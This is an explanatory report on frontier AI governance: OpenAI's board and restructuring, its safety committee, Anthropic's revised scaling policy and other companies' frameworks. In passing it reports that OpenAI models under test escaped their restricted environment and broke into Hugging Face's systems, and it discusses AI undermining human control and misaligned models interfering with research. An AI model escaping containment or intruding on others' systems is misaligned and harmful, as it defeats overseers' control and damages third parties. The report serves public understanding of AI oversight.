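A loss of trust can still be a safety problem. Part-time directors learn about a model's dangers mostly from management, so they cannot tell whether a release is safe if they cannot rely on the chief executive. Aprill and colleagues argued similarly that if the directors could not find out whether Altman was advancing the charity's wider purpose, their duties required them to act. According to Piedmont Exedra, a nonprofit-law expert whom Musk's side called at the trial agreed that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

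### Why legal control was not enough

No court or shareholder could have forced the directors to give way that week. They could have refused to resign and kept legal control of OpenAI, but the company would probably have had almost no staff left.

The employees' threat was powerful because they could leave together, and no company can replace 700 people at once. Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk to each person who signed, since they would have a new job alongside their colleagues. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), and was its exclusive supplier of cloud computing. OpenAI could not train or run its models without that computing power, which Microsoft could use to support the same researchers as its own employees.

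The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of existing shares that valued the company at $80 billion to $90 billion. Aprill and colleagues remark that the protest letter might have meant more if its signatories had not hoped to cash in. This does not prove they signed for money, since many may have admired Altman or thought the board reckless, and it is hard to refuse to sign a letter that hundreds of colleagues have signed. But both money and loyalty gave them reason to side with Altman, and the directors had nothing comparable to offer.

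The board could have explained why it dismissed Altman, but it gave the public only one sentence about candor and, by accounts from that week, did not satisfy even its own interim chief executive. Employees might have hesitated to back Altman if they believed he had misled the board, but they had no evidence to weigh. Lawyers often advise directors to say little about a dismissal because a detailed accusation can lead to a lawsuit. Because the board said so little, Altman's supporters were left to explain the dismissal to everyone else.

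According to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the staff also accused the directors of telling executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". This is a defensible view of a charity's duties, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and not to preserve a business. But it was much weaker as a plan, because the researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to ordinary shareholders, and the nonprofit would have lost control over it.

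#### Did the board simply act badly?

Another interpretation is that the structure was sound but these directors misused it. WilmerHale's criticisms support this. The board chose an interim chief executive who wanted her predecessor back, replaced her after two days, and lost the confidence of her successor. It also lost the support of Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. A board that had documented its case, consulted Microsoft and found a willing successor beforehand might have kept enough support to stay in office.

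Better preparation would not have changed who owned the shares, who supplied the computing power or how easily the staff could move. Those facts left the board little room for error. Consulting Microsoft in advance might also have given Altman time to rally support. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told California's attorney general that the episode showed the nonprofit was the junior partner in its own company. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, attribute the friction to pairing a nonprofit with a for-profit business.

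Both readings are probably partly right, and one case cannot show how much each contributed. The dismissal tested the basic question of whether a board without a financial interest could replace a popular chief executive against the wishes of people who did have a financial interest. It was not a clean test of safety against profit, because the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model.

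### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI completed a restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a PBC like Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the new company's shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation will receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

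The change ended the cap on investors' returns. It also gave the foundation ordinary shares, so a safety delay that lowers the company's valuation now reduces the foundation's wealth. The old nonprofit also stood to gain from the company's success, but only after investors had reached their caps.

The foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. Class N gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, points out that this power is not exclusive. Anthropic's trust, by comparison, elects four of seven directors.

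OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they oversee charitable assets in the states where the nonprofit operated and was incorporated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions on safety. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the result was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

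The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the conditions, and Delaware obtained similar ones. The table compares some of them with what outsiders knew by autumn 2026. It draws largely on a review by Not For Private Gain (2026).

| Condition | Public evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The foundation appoints all of the company's directors | In force |
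| Directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | In the company's charter, but OpenAI has not said which decisions count |
| The foundation's safety committee has a contractual right of approval | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| The company gives the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | No sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
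| A second director serves only on the foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The foundation gives the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control | No known occasion for it |

Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone. California's attorney general already supervised charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit in 2023, but the memorandum adds specific promises about safety and control that the state can ask a court to enforce. But the foundation's board can still decide to give up its controlling shares, and the notice period gives the attorney general time to object or sue but no automatic veto.

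### What the safety committee may do

Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require the company to take measures to reduce a risk, including "halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. For example, if a model scored just below OpenAI's danger threshold for cyberattacks but the committee doubted that the test was hard enough, it could stop the release without proving that anyone had broken a rule.

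The memorandum also departs from the balancing duty that PBC directors normally have. On safety and security issues, directors of OpenAI's company must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. On paper, this duty is stricter than that of Anthropic's directors. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize opposition to the restructuring, called this duty and the committee's halting power the restructuring's two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

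The mission is broad enough that a director who believes a less careful rival would otherwise win could conclude in good faith that a fast release is best for humanity. The committee's authority is also open to interpretation, because it covers "safety and security" and neither word has a published definition. If management treats a decision such as how much autonomy to give an agent as a product matter, the committee may first have to show that the decision falls under its authority.

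The halting power refers to releases, but much of the danger can arise before a release. The committee oversees safety practices in development and deployment, so it may have some authority over training and internal use, but the memorandum does not expressly give it the power to stop a training run. Stopping a public release would not have prevented the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models under test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

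The committee also depends on management for much of its information, as the old board did. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same safety information as that board. This helps if management keeps the company's board informed, but it would not have helped with a product launch that management never mentioned to any director. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

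The foundation could reduce this dependence by asking the company for a small technical staff that works only for the committee. The company must supply the people and technology the foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree about what that is, the foundation's board decides. But at the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

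### Who sits on the committee

The committee that OpenAI (2024) created in May 2024 could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four members, so he was helping to advise the board on the safety of his own decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI gave the committee an oversight role and the authority to delay launches, as Peters reported for The Verge. Altman and Taylor were no longer members. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the former lawyer and Sony executive Nicole Seligman, and the retired general Paul Nakasone.

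Kolter serves only on the foundation's board and observes the company's board without a vote. Until September 2026 he was the only director in that position. Eleven people now sit on the foundation's board, and nine of them, including D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone, also sit on the company's.

One practical benefit of overlapping boards is that the foundation's directors know what is happening in the business. But the people who oversee the company are then mostly the people who run its board. Stokel-Walker quotes Aprill as saying that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are notable OpenAI customers. The company's own board decides whether such a relationship compromises a director's independence.

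The same overlap leaves the committee less protected from being overruled. The foundation's board created the committee's powers and can change them, provided it warns California's attorney general about any material change. Nine of the eleven people voting on such a change would be directors of the company. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about what would preserve the foundation's independence.

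#### Paul Christiano's appointment

The conditions required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only on the foundation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a requirement for at least two such directors, including Kolter. OpenAI had said a second foundation director would "transition" to that role, which suggested someone would give up a seat on the company's board. Instead, the foundation recruited Paul Christiano, which added expertise and left every existing director in place.

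Christiano brought the committee expertise in how AI systems might escape human control. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, worked on training models from human feedback, and was later one of Anthropic's original trustees. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

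In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He feared that AI might soon automate AI research and sharply accelerate progress while developers were still training agents in ways that could teach them to undermine human control. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining the board because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he said his decision was not an endorsement of its safety practices.

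Some readers of Christiano's statement objected that safety researchers who join AI companies lose the freedom to criticize them. One asked whether he had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had never discussed it publicly, and added that he owned no OpenAI equity. His silence is a fair reason to wonder how openly he would report a dispute. His lack of shares counts in his favor, as do his published risk estimates, which would make it hard for him to approve a weak safety case.

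If the rest of the committee has not changed since 2024, two of its five members now serve only on the foundation's board. They could not outvote the other three, but either could resign and explain why.

### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

In October 2025 Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Kolter gave some evidence the following May, when he testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data before a final review had also held up releases on many other occasions, and that management had not resisted.

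Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified under oath that it has used its power to delay models. But his account, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, leaves out which models were delayed, for how long and why. It could describe a three-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month delay that loses a major customer. Management's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

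In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company presented this as a requirement of its own safety framework, not as an order from the committee. There is no public record of the committee halting a model over management's objection, or halting one that had passed the company's thresholds.

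## Written safety commitments and what happens when they bind

The thresholds that OpenAI's safety committee may overrule come from the company's frontier safety policy, its published rules for assessing and handling catastrophic risk. Anthropic released the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By March 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies.

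In its original policy, Anthropic promised to stop under stated conditions. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had reached a threshold similar to one for which the old policy had required far stronger safeguards.

### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment specifies a dangerous level of capability, called a capability threshold, and the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches it. It also sets out what the company must do if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, which is usually to hold back the model or stop training it.

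Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The matching safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, special access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model.

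Suppose testers find in March that a new model gives this kind of help, and the filters won't be ready until May. A complete if-then commitment requires the company to hold the model back until May. If the commitment names the filters but doesn't require the company to wait for them, it can still release the model in March.

This form lets a company decide on the rule before it has a finished model and customers waiting. It also gives engineers a reason to start on the safeguards early. But the company has to predict, sometimes years ahead, which abilities will be dangerous and what would contain them, and test results may not establish whether a model has crossed the threshold.

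### The promise to pause, 2023–2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's 2023 policy as a public promise to train or release dangerous models only with safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. If Anthropic reached a new level without the required safeguards, it would pause.

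Anthropic's commitments always had an exception. At first, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that the exception made every commitment conditional in principle. But it was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitments were binding.

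Anthropic found four shortfalls when it reviewed its first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists them on its page of policy updates:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without first updating the policy.
- It left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the required safety margin.

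Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had put safety at more than minimal risk. The next version of its safety policy, in October 2024, extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin. Anthropic had technical reasons for both changes, since rushing tests makes them worse and nobody could calculate the margin reliably. Still, it is hard to hold a company to its rules if it relaxes the ones it has missed.

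The policy had its largest known effect in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would not help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had to build filters into the systems that serve its customers and deal with complaints when the filters blocked legitimate work. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards) without a policy like this one.

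The same month, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the ASL-3 standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 excluded all other sophisticated insiders too. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few employees. That may well be right, but Anthropic weakened the standard in the same month that it had to meet it.

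### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. Once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote AI researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to make an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had identified the main risks from misaligned models and reduced them to an acceptable level. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

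Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the threshold and the duty to produce an affirmative case. It also removed the language that had committed Anthropic to pausing, the sequence of future safety levels, and the thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic kept all of its existing safeguards, as Williams and Freund emphasize, but weakened its promises about future ones. The old policy called for security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Version 3.0 turned this into a recommendation for the whole industry.

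In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it believes the benefits justify going ahead. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that did this in a structured way.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to also cover less severe disasters, but to require a more capable model. The threshold had covered models that could significantly help a well-supported team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. It now covers damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but only if the model can replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to such weapons.

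Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. It reduced the staff entitled to an unredacted Risk Report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

### What Anthropic now promises

The current policy contains four kinds of promise, and they differ mainly in what happens if Anthropic doesn't keep them.

| Kind of promise | Example | If Anthropic falls short |
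|---|---|---|
| Company plan | Keep ASL-3 safeguards on models that could help make chemical or biological weapons | It reports the change, but has no stated duty to pause |
| Industry recommendation | Protect models against theft by foreign governments | No consequence, because Anthropic has not committed to doing this alone |
| Roadmap goal | Build an automated system that finds more jailbreaks than outside hunters do | It publishes the failure |
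| Competitor-contingent commitment | Match rivals' safety if all of them have strong safety measures | It delays development and release |

The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic sets and grades itself. By April 2026 the company had met two of them by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping more user data could improve its safeguards. In October, almost three months early, it met a harder goal for an automated system that finds jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company compared the system with the results of its public bounty programs between April and September. This goal was more informative than the other two because it had a measurable standard that Anthropic could have failed to meet.

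Anthropic can also change its goals. It has promised to try not to make them easier just because it cannot meet them. That promise is useful, but it leaves the company to judge its own motives.

Only the competitor-contingent commitments, in Appendix A of the policy, still require Anthropic to delay. They cover three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

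- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all the others with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.
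- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither duty to delay applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when commercial pressure on safety is likely to be greatest. According to the appendix, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision open.

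Anthropic's management can also propose changes to any of these terms. A change needs the approval of the board, which must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has no veto over the policy but elects most of the directors. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. The policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic meets its legal duties under laws such as SB 53 through a separate compliance framework.

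### The threshold for automated AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other danger closer and leave less time to prepare. Under version 3.4, one of the two ways Anthropic can meet its threshold for such AI is to have models that can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three conditions. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, aggregate AI capabilities improve at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

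To explain "double", Anthropic supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which gives a 9× "effective scale-up". Such gains multiply, so two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81×. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means achieving about 81× in one year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18×.

This is much harder than doubling researchers' output. If computing power still grew only 3× in that year, reaching 81× would require algorithms to improve 27×, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Anthropic similarly warns, in general terms, that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

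The definition has changed twice. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 then excluded cases in which AI only prevents a slowdown. For instance, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI but AI kept it steady, the threshold would not be met, even though AI had doubled the rate.

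Anthropic makes the exclusion because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is not evidence of that. But a company in this position would depend on AI for half of its progress, so a misaligned model would have many opportunities to interfere with its work. The policy covers that danger under a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and Anthropic's main promise there is to describe the risk in its Risk Reports.

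### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

Anthropic disclosed in the paperwork for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it admitted that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on what its current models had done.

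The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said the model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The outside evaluator METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold in July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

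Using forecasts has a safety advantage because capability measurements lag behind the research that produced the models, and a company that waits for the measurements may respond months too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that the filing did not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or when it expected it.

Under the policy, Anthropic's plans at this threshold are to:

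- pursue ambitious research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models
- test its models systematically for signs of misalignment, including by examining their internal workings
- make its own jailbreak testing better than its public bounty programs, which it had already done
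- report on all of this, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training, withhold a model or slow its research. It also did not require the company to secure its models against foreign governments or make a strong argument that they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, both of which are recommendations to the industry.

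Anthropic may not even have to commission an outside review. The policy's procedures require a full review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The company based its announcement on future models, so it could argue that it does not have such a model yet. The trust can remove this uncertainty by requesting a review itself.

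The old policy would have required more. Version 2.2 had a threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 adopted Anthropic's working definition of it. If a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have needed security against state-backed theft, and would have had to pause if that security was not ready. The current definition is not identical, so it is not certain that Anthropic would have crossed the old threshold in November. But it was close to a point where keeping its earlier promise could have been very expensive.

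Anthropic did then take two costly steps that the plans for this threshold did not require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new frontier models on November 30. Its chief executive also announced a delay to its next training run.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which the company substantially revised in April 2025. It has two levels of danger, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and for harmful manipulation. The table compares those two versions with Anthropic's current policy.

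| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top threshold for automated AI research | Progress at double the normal rate, or models that could replace all research staff | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Models that could fully automate any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |
| If safeguards are not ready | No general duty to stop | No release at High; development halts at Critical until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | No general release until a company body accepts the safety case |
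| If rivals are less careful | Stronger safeguards remain recommendations | OpenAI may lower its requirements if it says so publicly and judges that overall risk will not rise much | Security levels are recommendations to the whole field, and their value depends on wide adoption |

OpenAI therefore kept a stopping rule like the one Anthropic dropped, and it relied on its framework when it slowed work on Astra in August 2026. But its top threshold for automated research comes much later than Anthropic's. Progress at twice the normal rate would meet Anthropic's threshold, whereas OpenAI's measure of speed requires five times the 2024 rate. A firm promise may restrain a company less in the near term than a weaker one that applies sooner.

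All three companies also allow themselves to do less if competitors do less. Each argues that one company's restraint may achieve little and could backfire.

### Would one company's pause make things worse?

Anthropic's version of the argument is a prediction that if a careful developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence what happens. Anthropic acknowledges in both versions 3.0 and 3.4 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

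Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival has a 20% chance, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that neither causes one is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so the total risk is 24%. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 20%. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the rival's risk above 24%, an increase of more than a fifth.

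A pause by the careful company could increase the risk from its rival. The company's customers and researchers might move to the rival and help it go faster. The rival might also drop safeguards it had adopted only to keep up, or lose access to safety research it had been copying. But a pause could also reduce the risk, because the rival might take more care under less competitive pressure, and governments might be alarmed into acting. If the rival's risk fell to 18% as a result, the pause would have cut the total risk by a quarter.

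The result depends heavily on how dangerous the careful company is. If its own risk is 1%, the total is 20.8%, and a small change in the rival's behavior would make a pause harmful. If it is 15%, the total is 32%, and the rival would have to become 60% more dangerous before a pause did harm. Anthropic's old promise applied only when its own risk was unacceptably high, which is when the argument against pausing is weakest.

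Anthropic's case is stronger if the two companies' risks are not independent. Both companies might use similar training methods and fail for the same reason. If the careful company caused a catastrophe only in scenarios where the rival did too, the total risk would be 20% whether or not the careful company stopped. Pausing would then have no benefit, and it would do harm if it raised the rival's risk at all.

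The length of the pause matters too. A six-week pause to finish filters gives rivals little time to take a company's customers. After a three-year pause, the company may no longer be a frontier developer. Anthropic's argument is persuasive against an open-ended promise to stop, but it doesn't rule out promising a short, fixed delay.

### Is a promise that can be rewritten still a promise?

Karnofsky has defended the new policy in a personal capacity. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself, but he thinks the old requirements were a design mistake. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within about two years. He saw no realistic way to protect those models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly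 that the effect would be similar.

His other main argument is that a company can go a long time without being able to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high, despite extensive work that included a randomized trial. Karnofsky fears that outsiders would dismiss a pause under those conditions as a false alarm.

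The old rule could also have distorted the tests. Staff have a strong reason to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold if declaring that it has would halt the company. Williams and Freund find this argument persuasive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and although they were "rather negative" about version 3.0 at first, they came to think that honesty about constraints was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

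They still see a loss. A company that broke a promise to pause by releasing a model would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. If it instead published a report calling the risk unacceptable and then released the model anyway, it would probably attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

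Other critics are harsher. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Its signatories include the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. The statement appeared on November 18, 2026, before Anthropic's stock market listing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its own criticism the same day, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*.

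"Weakened" is accurate for the promise to pause and for future security. "Quietly" is mostly unfair, because Anthropic announced the rewrite, gave its reasons and keeps a public list of changes. "Quietly" fits the November announcement better, since two days later Zinner could find it only in the amended prospectus, not in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The more serious objection is about timing. People make binding promises because they expect to be tempted later. If the company can withdraw its promise when it sees that the promise is about to constrain it, the promise gives outsiders little protection. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy was always open to revision, and that nobody should have to follow a bad rule just because it is old. Both points are true, but they could equally be used to defend withdrawing any promise Anthropic makes in the future.

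Karnofsky's defense explains well why the 2023 promise needed to change, but it is less convincing as a reason for replacing that promise with so little. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability. Neither measure would have forced the company to stop competing with other labs.

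They also argue that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for laws that would solve it. Anthropic has since campaigned more for such laws, and its chief executive proposed principles for frontier AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

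### How outsiders rate the policies

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published scores for twelve companies' frontier safety policies. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best features of all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development.

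These scores are for documents, so a company can improve its score by writing a stricter promise, whether or not it intends to keep it. Anthropic's score is based on the version of its policy that still contained the promise to pause.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers conduct. For the winter 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including their safety policies, their handling of current harms and their openness. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The institute published another edition in summer 2026.

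The institute is not neutral. Its chair, Max Tegmark, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and it chooses what the experts assess. But Anthropic was at or near the top of the winter grades, so the index does not appear to have been biased against it in particular. Even the top-ranked company can receive a poor grade for preventing the outcome it says it fears most.

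## Who decides whether a model may be trained, used or released

A frontier safety policy affects a model only when someone applies it. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive normally has a say in the final decision on whether a model may be trained, used or released, with advice from staff whom management appoints.

A developer could require approval before a large training run (a training gate), before staff use the model in their work (an internal gate), and before customers can use it (a release gate).

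### What a company can know at each gate

At the training gate, there is no model to test yet, so the evidence consists of forecasts based on smaller or earlier models and facts about the company. These facts include how well it isolates its computers, who will watch the training run and how quickly they could stop it. At the internal gate, testers can measure what a finished model or a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) can do and how it behaves. At the release gate, there is also evidence about filters and other protections against customers who want to misuse the model.

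Internal use of a model is not necessarily safer than public release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns, in its recommendations for the whole industry, that a company's internal tools may be less restricted than its products. For models at the highest level of capability, it recommends controls that even the company's chief executive would find hard to get around.

The table summarizes the two companies' published rules. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of company leaders who review dangerous capabilities and recommend safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out its policy.

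| Gate | Company | Main evidence | Who decides | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI | Forecasts, then tests on a checkpoint if the model might be dangerous during development | Chief executive or a delegate | The advisory group can ask for deeper tests |
| Training | Anthropic | The latest Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No stated default |
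| Internal use | OpenAI | Tests of agents that substantially advance the state of the art | Chief executive or a delegate | The advisory group can ask for deeper tests |
| Internal use | Anthropic | Risk analysis, which may appear after use begins | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No stated default |
| Release | OpenAI | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate | It has treated some models as dangerous because it could not rule it out |
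| Release | Anthropic | A Risk Report or a separate analysis of the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No stated default, though it added safeguards in such a case in 2025 |

Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government project would require a safety case before every large training run, but neither company's rules do. OpenAI's rules come closer, since they can apply to a checkpoint and halt development at the Critical level, but a checkpoint exists only after the training run has begun.

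### Astra's route through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps for a new frontier model:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, using the best tools available. This approximates what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results in a Capabilities Report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a deeper study, such as expert testing or a laboratory trial.
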